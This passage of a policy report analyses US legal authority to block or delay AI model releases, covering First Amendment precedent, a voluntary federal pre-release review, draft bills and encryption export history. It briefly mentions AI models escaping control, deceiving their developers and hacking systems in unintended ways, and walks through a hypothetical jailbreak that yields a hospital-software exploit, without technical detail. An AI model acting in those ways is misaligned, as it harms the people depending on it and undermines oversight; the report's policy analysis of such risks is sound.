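Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed an export licence to post the program online, where foreigners could read it. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled 2 to 1 in his favour. The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas. They objected that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards, including proper court review.

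Other judges do not have to follow Bernstein, though they may find its detailed argument persuasive. The full court withdrew the decision a few months later to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing code without a licence, but would need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes a computer do something, the court gave the government more room to regulate it than to regulate an ordinary essay. The government must still show that the harm it wants to prevent is real and that its rule would reduce that harm. The court sent the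 case back because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the old ones met this test.

These cases raise different questions for a model's weights than for its answers. People cannot read weights as they read source code, so weights look more like object code, which the Bernstein panel did not address. But researchers study and exchange weights, which supports the argument that posting them is scientific communication. A model's answers look more like speech, and Americans have a right to receive information as well as to express it. But in 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its output was speech.

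If courts treated a model or its answers as protected speech, the June order would face objections similar to those in Bernstein, because Lutnick set no standard for granting a licence and no end date, and the law leaves little room for a court to review BIS. Under the Junger test, the government would need evidence about what Fable could do for an attacker. Anthropic's claim that weaker models found the same flaws would then matter in court as well as in the policy debate.

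Anthropic's case in California rests on a different part of First Amendment law. Lin decided that officials had punished the company for what its leaders said about AI policy, not that a model is speech. A developer with evidence of that motive could make the same argument against any of these powers, but the loss in Washington shows that judges can disagree about much the same evidence.

### Could any of these laws stop a release to Americans?

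No existing law clearly allows the government to stop a private American developer from releasing a model to US citizens in the United States, but several laws can make such a release harder or more expensive.

| Authority | When it takes effect | Could it keep a model from US citizens at home? |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | When the company receives it | Only indirectly, if the company cannot separate Americans from foreigners |
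| New entry on the control list | When BIS puts a rule into force | Only indirectly, for the same reason |
| Remote Access Security Act | After Congress passes it and BIS writes rules | No, it covers foreign users |
| Emergency economic powers | On the President's order | No, if the sale involves no foreign interest |
| Defense Production Act | On the government's order | Possibly, but only after findings that fit a model badly |
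| Supply-chain-risk designation | At once in the Anthropic case | No, it concerns government purchases |
| Contract terms | When the developer signs | Only if the developer agrees |

If a developer can reliably check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June, it can cut off foreigners and keep serving everyone else. Trusted access makes this easier because the developer already knows who its customers are. As identity checks improve, export control will therefore become less useful for keeping models from American criminals.

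However, officials may not need to win in court. Even an export letter with a doubtful legal basis can persuade a company to delay a release, for Americans too, because a company that has just launched a product may lose many customers before a judge rules. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they do not follow the voluntary route in the President's June order.

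## How does the federal review before release work, and is it voluntary?

The voluntary route Kessler mentioned to Congress is the federal review that President Trump created on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Developers may legally decline to take part, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all gone through it, and critics say the companies had little real choice.

### The text of the order

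Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review with four parts:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and the president's science adviser.
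3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners, although some press reports, including Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), describe it as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay limited to the partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

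The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials decide a model is dangerous, and it gives them no power to refuse a release.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump could hardly have imposed such a requirement on his own. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order can create a licensing regime only if Congress has already passed a law that provides the power.

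But the disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a company could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 40 days instead of 30.

Earlier drafts were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one draft allowed 90 days rather than 30, and an early version would have made the review mandatory. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the shorter period because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

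Testing before release was not new. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let CAISI test their models since 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

The order gave the security agencies a much larger part. About a week after Trump signed it, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. By October the Commerce Department was managing the reviews, according to sources in Curi (2026), *Inside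 Trump's new AI playbook*, although the order gives Commerce only a consulting role. Perhaps the NSA sets the threshold and Commerce handles the daily work, but the government has not explained how they divide the responsibilities.

### GPT-5.6

Officials began limiting releases before they had finished the framework. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the administration's request, it instead gave the model to roughly 20 customers that it did not name.

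Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", a much larger role than being shown a list. Altman's public comments support this second account. He said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

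Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 became public the next day. The request had delayed general access by 13 days. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own risk threshold, so the company probably would not have imposed the same limit without the request. OpenAI also said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

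### Choosing the trusted partners

The July dispute over who chose the customers went beyond GPT-5.6. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) writes that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now need government approval for their partner lists. Her article relies on the CNBC report that the White House disputed, but the order calls for joint selection, so officials were almost certainly involved in some way. It is unclear whether a developer could add a customer that officials opposed.

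There is a good argument for involving the government, because it may have intelligence about a customer that the developer lacks, as officials believed they had about the South Korean company on Anthropic's list. But the developer usually knows better which organisations maintain important software and could use the model well.

De Mooy wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had access, under unpublished criteria. An organisation not on the list therefore cannot tell whether officials rejected it or never considered it. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in the selection against companies it was in conflict with.

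The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the critical infrastructure operators that should get help with their defences, including access to covered models where appropriate. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, objects that such institutions lack the security-cleared staff and government contacts to use classified information. They could still benefit if a larger partner fixed the software they use, but they are unlikely to have much influence over the list.

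### The unpublished framework

OpenAI's Sam Altman had seen the proposed version of the framework by late July, according to a CNBC report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. The agencies finished the framework in August.

As of 13 October, the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026). If it did, Britain's AISI could lose the chance to test American models before release.

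Some of the secrecy has a sound reason. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A timetable would not help attackers in that way, yet De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case left basic matters undefined, including when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension and what happens when the period ends.

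Congress may not learn much more than the public. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Astra, Argon and later models

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before its release in September. Altman called the process productive and said it was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He did not say what officials had tested or whether they had asked for changes.

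Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and limited access to vetted cybersecurity partners. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that Google also gave the US government early access and planned to use the first testers' feedback to guide a broader release. Google's own Fairwind programme vets the partners and forbids them to share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Neither article mentions officials approving individual customers.

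Curi's sources confirmed on 6 October that the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and "now Google". Her report came too early to cover Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the other models the three companies released in November.

A developer may also hold back a model for its own reasons. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A delayed or limited release therefore doesn't by itself show government pressure.

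### Licensing or cooperation?

Under de facto licensing, no law requires developers to get approval, but they wait for it because refusing would leave them worse off. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that the review works this way in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the government now determines which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the steps together amount to one. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions, so the two are not independent assessments.

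On this view, the June order against Anthropic showed other developers what could happen to them. Officials' statements give the argument some support. Sacks defended the June order partly by saying that Anthropic had failed to honour Executive Order 14409, although compliance with section 3 of the executive order was supposed to be optional. Like Kessler in his testimony, he linked the use of a binding power to a company's failure to cooperate.

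In explaining why it limited GPT-5.6, OpenAI called compliance the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a longer wait if it refused. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, summed up her objection to the process as "No law. No process. No oversight."

Other critics think the government's conduct was worse than licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the Anthropic order came after the launch and wasn't based on an agreed threshold. Under ordinary licensing, a company knows it needs a licence and can wait for an answer before serving customers.

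The administration and its supporters describe the review as cooperation in which the developer makes the final decision. The order supports this description because it neither requires developers to submit a model nor penalises them for refusing. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) concluded that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) agreed, and criticised Trump for not making the review mandatory. But both articles appeared in the first week of June, before the government acted against Fable 5.

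Developers also have their own reasons to take part. The government can test a model against classified information about attacks, and a successful review may reassure customers. The Blaze reports that Google and Altman expressed support for the order. OpenAI also defended CAISI when the center's future was in doubt, which suggests that the company does more than tolerate government testing.

Powerful officials also oppose turning the review into a barrier. According to Curi, Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry about slowing model development. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the president's AI task force, told her that innovation must not be bottlenecked.

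The long history of voluntary testing shows that developers saw some benefit in it, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed freely to the new arrangements, because letting CAISI examine a model is a smaller concession than letting officials decide who may buy it. Even in May, Axios reported that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

Disagreements between companies and the government reveal more about whether the review is voluntary than participation does, because a developer would take part whether it welcomed the review or feared punishment. OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone but agreed to wait. Anthropic kept Fable 5 online after officials asked it to withdraw the model, and received a binding order the same day. The government got its way both times, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and early July.

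Those cases came before the agencies finished the framework, and the public accounts of Astra and Argon describe no similar disagreement. The system may have become more cooperative since then, or developers may have learned not to resist. Several kinds of evidence could show which:

- **A release against officials' wishes.** If a developer went ahead and suffered no penalty, that would count strongly against de facto licensing.
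- **The rule for day 31.** If a developer can proceed when the review period ends, officials have advice to offer but no veto. If it must wait for a green light, they have a veto in practice.
- **A disputed customer.** Correspondence about the partner lists would show whether a developer can overrule an official's objection.
- **The record of past reviews.** Their length, their outcomes and any changes that officials requested would show whether reviews usually end on time.

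The government could publish most of this without revealing the tests themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to:

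- monitor its models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outsider assess them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

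These commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, concern how a company manages its models. They give the government no say over when a model is released or who may use it. A board could delay a release after a bad audit, but the company would still make the decision.

This approach suits the summer's hacking incidents, which happened too early for a review shortly before release to prevent them. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which the order's cyber benchmark leaves out.

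On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies and set dates, CNA reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

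None of these milestones involves permission to release a model or gives the public a way to check whether a company's standards are demanding. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told WBOI that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

Curi reports that Kupor and other officials expect securities law to provide some discipline, because auditors will report to corporate boards. That could discourage a company from hiding bad results from investors, but it would do less to stop a company from releasing a model after honestly disclosing a risk.

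Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as moving in the opposite direction from the June order, towards lighter regulation. But the accord did not replace the review, which Curi described a week later as an existing process. Developers now have two voluntary arrangements, one for testing certain models before release and one for controlling models throughout development.

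The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, may change both. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

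Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Yet they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account. Unless Congress acts, the government can penalize companies that ignore the warning only through powers it already has, such as export controls.

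## What would a law on blocking releases need to contain?

Congress has never passed a law that lets the government stop the release of an AI model because the model is dangerous. Its members drafted several bills on dangerous models in 2026, most of them after the Fable 5 shutdown in June and the Hugging Face attack in July. Some would let officials hold back or withdraw a model, while others would only require developers to disclose risks, report incidents and submit to audits.

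### Which proposals include a power to stop a release?

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June, before the Fable 5 dispute. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists large developers' main duties as publishing safety plans, reporting serious incidents and hiring licensed auditors. A court could order a developer to carry out those duties, but no official could block a release because the model was dangerous. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little.

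In July, the two members turned the core of the draft into a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It keeps the disclosure duties and adds emergency orders that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November, three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

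Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for a power to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the most far-reaching proposal. Their bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

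| Proposal | Power to stop a release? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | No | Courts could only enforce disclosure, audits and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Yes, once a model is in use | The model has caused a serious incident |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Yes, through a ban and a pause | The system counts as superintelligence, or exceeds a computing limit during the pause |
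| Anthropic's draft, reported in November | Yes | A federal judge agrees to halt the model |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Yes | The model poses a serious and immediate danger |

### What should trigger review?

Developers need to know before they start training whether a law will cover their model. The amount of computing used in training is a popular threshold because a company can calculate it in advance. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later rounds of training towards the total. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply from 10^25 operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

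De Mooy objects that computing power is only a rough screen. A developer can stay just under the limit, and better methods produce the same ability with less computation. The FRONTIER Act makes the second problem worse, because officials could raise the threshold but never lower it. If a dangerous model needed only half as much computation in 2028, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

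Several bills add a financial test to exempt small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs an annual audit if it has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it also needs continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. Because both tests require revenue, a rich laboratory with no customers would escape both duties. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by covering a company that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

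A revenue test works badly for an emergency power. As Broadband Breakfast describes the Kill Switch Act, it covers an operator only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Under that test, a model like Fable 5 would probably fall outside the law three days after its launch, however dangerous it was.

Tested capability is closest to what officials worry about, but the current federal review keeps its capability threshold secret. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to make the criteria public. De Mooy points out that the government did this for decades with encryption exports, publishing the key lengths it controlled while keeping its assessment methods classified.

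Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review's real use is to give the government early notice of new offensive and defensive abilities. That is a good reason to hide test results, but a weaker one for hiding which kinds of ability lead to a review, since developers already publish their own lists. A workable law could use computing power to decide which models to examine and published capability criteria to decide which of them to restrict.

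### Who should decide?

In June, the Commerce Department both judged the danger and issued the order. The Atlantic Council proposes separating these jobs. CAISI would evaluate the model, CISA would supply information about threats, and BIS could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. The FRONTIER Act would leave both the finding and the order to the Commerce Secretary, who would also appoint the new under secretary in charge of AI security.

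CAISI would need far more money and staff for this role. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's present budget. The Cato Institute notes that the draft's provisions on CAISI would expire after three years, so a blocking law that depended on CAISI's findings could still be in force when CAISI was no longer there to produce them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar concentration of power in the existing review, in which the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. But the Pentagon, which is still fighting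 Anthropic in court, would choose them, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the government.

Anthropic's draft gives the final decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend it. This gives developers the best protection against a political decision, and Anthropic, as a developer, has an obvious interest in that. Judges know little about testing models, but they regularly issue temporary orders within days based on expert evidence, so the extra step need not take long.

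### What evidence should the government need?

The FRONTIER Act requires a present or impending "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or by escaping control. Baker Botts reports the same figures in Anthropic's draft and adds that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But both texts concern future harm, so the lack of past incidents on this scale would not prevent an order.

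The Atlantic Council would instead require written proof of broad, ongoing harm. That standard is harder to abuse, because officials would have to point to harm that had already happened. But it would also prevent them from acting on a danger that friendly researchers discovered before attackers did.

Congress would also need to decide whether a model is dangerous if competing models can do the same thing. This was the main factual dispute about Fable 5, and the FRONTIER Act does not clearly resolve it. Its definition covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that rival models already offered it. But the exception for public information applies only if people can find the information somewhere "other than a foundation model", which the government could have cited in response.

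Careful drafting alone would not improve the tests that a law relies on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. One answer is to develop the tests first. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would set up a federal testing programme and have officials use its results to recommend certification and licensing rules, according to the text on congress.wiki. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part and forbid any that did not comply from deploying their systems, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The ban would help to get the tests done, and their results would give later rules a firmer basis.

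### How long could a review last, and what could officials order?

De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives reasons. An understaffed agency might miss the deadline, allowing the release of a dangerous model, but it could still act if it had an emergency power. The deadline would prevent a repeat of the uncertainty over GPT-5.6.

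She would also limit officials to a short list of decisions:

- release as planned;
- release with conditions, such as stronger safeguards;
- limited deployment;
- a short delay to gather more evidence;
- restriction under a named law.

A list like this makes it harder to jump straight to a full shutdown. A law that allows limited deployment would also need rules on who gets access. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A small utility could then see whether it qualifies.

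The FRONTIER Act contains no waiting period before release. A developer must publish its risk assessment before or when it deploys a new model, so the Commerce Department might first see the assessment on launch day. However, the bill's emergency orders could apply to models that a company uses only internally, and large developers would report on the risks of internal use every three months. The bill could therefore have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The Kill Switch Act probably could not have covered them, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

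An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This provision is aimed at distillation, but a Chinese developer could ignore it. No order could recall open weights after their release, although the bill would require a new risk report before a developer published them.

### How could a developer appeal, and when would an order expire?

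Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close. The process would then run as follows:

1. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
2. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The government must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
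3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest, unless a final order replaces it.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but needs a new finding each time.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until a final order exists, it can challenge a provisional one there only on constitutional grounds. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before a judge heard any non-constitutional challenge. The hearing offers some protection, but an official the Secretary appoints may run it. The Secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones.

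Under the Atlantic Council's tighter version, the government would have to send the written finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, compared with three days for notice to Congress under the FRONTIER Act. Orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. If a developer left a serious flaw unrepaired, the government might have no new evidence, and the order would lapse while the danger remained. Congress could avoid this by counting a fresh test of the same flaw as new evidence.

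### What would make the rules bind?

A company that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act, or $20 million under the Kill Switch Act. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so either maximum fine would take more than its entire revenue. A company with $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay $10 million. For the largest developers, the stronger deterrents in the FRONTIER Act are a court injunction and up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order. Landes reports that the Sanders–Casar bill allows up to 20 years.

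Both the FRONTIER Act and the June draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the disclosure rules. State attorneys general could also bring cases. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says this keeps the federal government from being a "single point of failure". But state officials could not issue emergency orders, so none would be issued if the Commerce Secretary chose not to use that power.

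A law also has to bind the government, or officials could avoid its safeguards by sending another export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken for that reason. But officials who cited a different reason, such as foreign espionage or a smaller danger, could argue that export controls were still available. Congress could close this gap by applying the same rule to every order that limits a model's release on national-security grounds.

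### State and European laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's and New York's focus on published safety plans and incident reports, and neither requires official approval before a model is released. The June draft could have overridden all three, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

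The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and apparently from requiring outside certification before release. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

The European Union already has the kind of power that Congress is debating. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine based on turnover rises with a company's growth, unlike a fixed daily fine. The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it to Americans.

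### Testing the Atlantic Council's rules on a jailbreak

Suppose a bank's security team reports to CAISI on a Monday that it has jailbroken a popular model. The model wrote a working exploit for an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use. Nobody has yet seen an attack. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, the case might go like this:

1. **Public criteria.** CAISI checks whether the report describes a listed ability. If the list includes writing exploits for unknown flaws, the review begins. If the model had only explained an old flaw, the developer would handle it as an ordinary bug.
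2. **Severity.** CAISI repeats the test and gives the same task to other models. It could use a severity scale like the one that Anthropic began drafting with its partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published a draft with the same four criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each is scored from zero to three and that the gain in capability counts most. If other models write the same exploit, the gain is zero. If the jailbroken model performs like one with no safeguards, it is three.
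3. **Written finding.** Suppose the gain is three. CAISI still cannot show broad, ongoing harm, because there have been no attacks, so BIS must wait. The developer may fix the problem voluntarily. If criminals use the method against several hospitals on Thursday, CAISI can make its finding.
4. **Order and notice.** BIS orders the developer to suspend public access, and the finding reaches the congressional committees by Saturday.
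5. **Expiry.** The developer trains a filter that blocks the method, and CAISI confirms that it works. The order lapses after 30 days at the latest, unless new evidence justifies a renewal.

On the public evidence, the proposal would have prevented the June shutdown, since the order would have failed at the third step. Nobody has shown that Amazon's jailbreak caused any harm. But in the example, the proposal also makes the government wait from Monday to Thursday to address a known danger. A better rule would also let CAISI act on an imminent risk if its own tests showed a large gain over other available tools.

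The example also depends on the bank coming forward. The Atlantic Council recognises that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to an order against them. Mandatory reporting would help, but the incidents that developers must report under the FRONTIER Act are stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. The Act does not clearly require a developer to report a serious jailbreak that it discovers before anyone uses it.

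### What can the new Congress do?

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will choose which bills get hearings and votes. In the Senate, they would still normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce them.

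President Trump could veto any of them. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. CBS News reports that he called off a first signing of his June order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. That makes him likely to veto a broad licensing law or a development pause. His response to an emergency power is harder to predict. His administration has already shut down a model, so it may welcome firmer legal authority, but the FRONTIER Act would also restrict its use of other laws.

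Republican support therefore matters, but Democrats may lose some of it over state laws. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state rules that are weaker than the federal ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. That would suit Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January and opposes a federal ceiling on state rules, but the bill would lose its Republican author.

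The Kill Switch Act is still in committee, but Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress begins. Democrats disagree about who should handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

Even under a signed law, the administration would still decide whether to issue an order. But from January, the new majorities' committee chairs can subpoena the unpublished framework for the federal review, the risk assessment behind the Fable 5 order and CAISI's findings, all without the President's signature. Those documents would help Congress decide how much evidence a blocking law should require.

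## What did earlier controls on US technology do to the industries concerned?

Limits on releasing AI models are too new for anyone to have measured their long-run effect on American developers. Export controls on encryption software, commercial satellites and computer chips have a longer record. The US government imposed them for national-security reasons, and American companies lost foreign business in all three industries. Estimates of the losses vary enormously, and there is less evidence about how the controls affected security.

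### Encryption in the 1990s

At the start of the 1990s, US law treated most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. From 1992, mass-market programs with keys of 40 bits or fewer could go through the Commerce Department's much lighter process instead. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. DES, the federal encryption standard of the time, used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many.

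The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined this policy in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). It found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit soon looked weak. In 1995, a researcher in France found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations. In January 1996, an MIT student did the same with a single $83,000 computer.

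Officials wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption so that intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. The council concluded that they had partly succeeded. American companies made over half of the world's information-technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software. But the major powers used their own encryption, which export controls could not affect. Few Americans used encryption either, so the controls do not fully explain why it was rare abroad.

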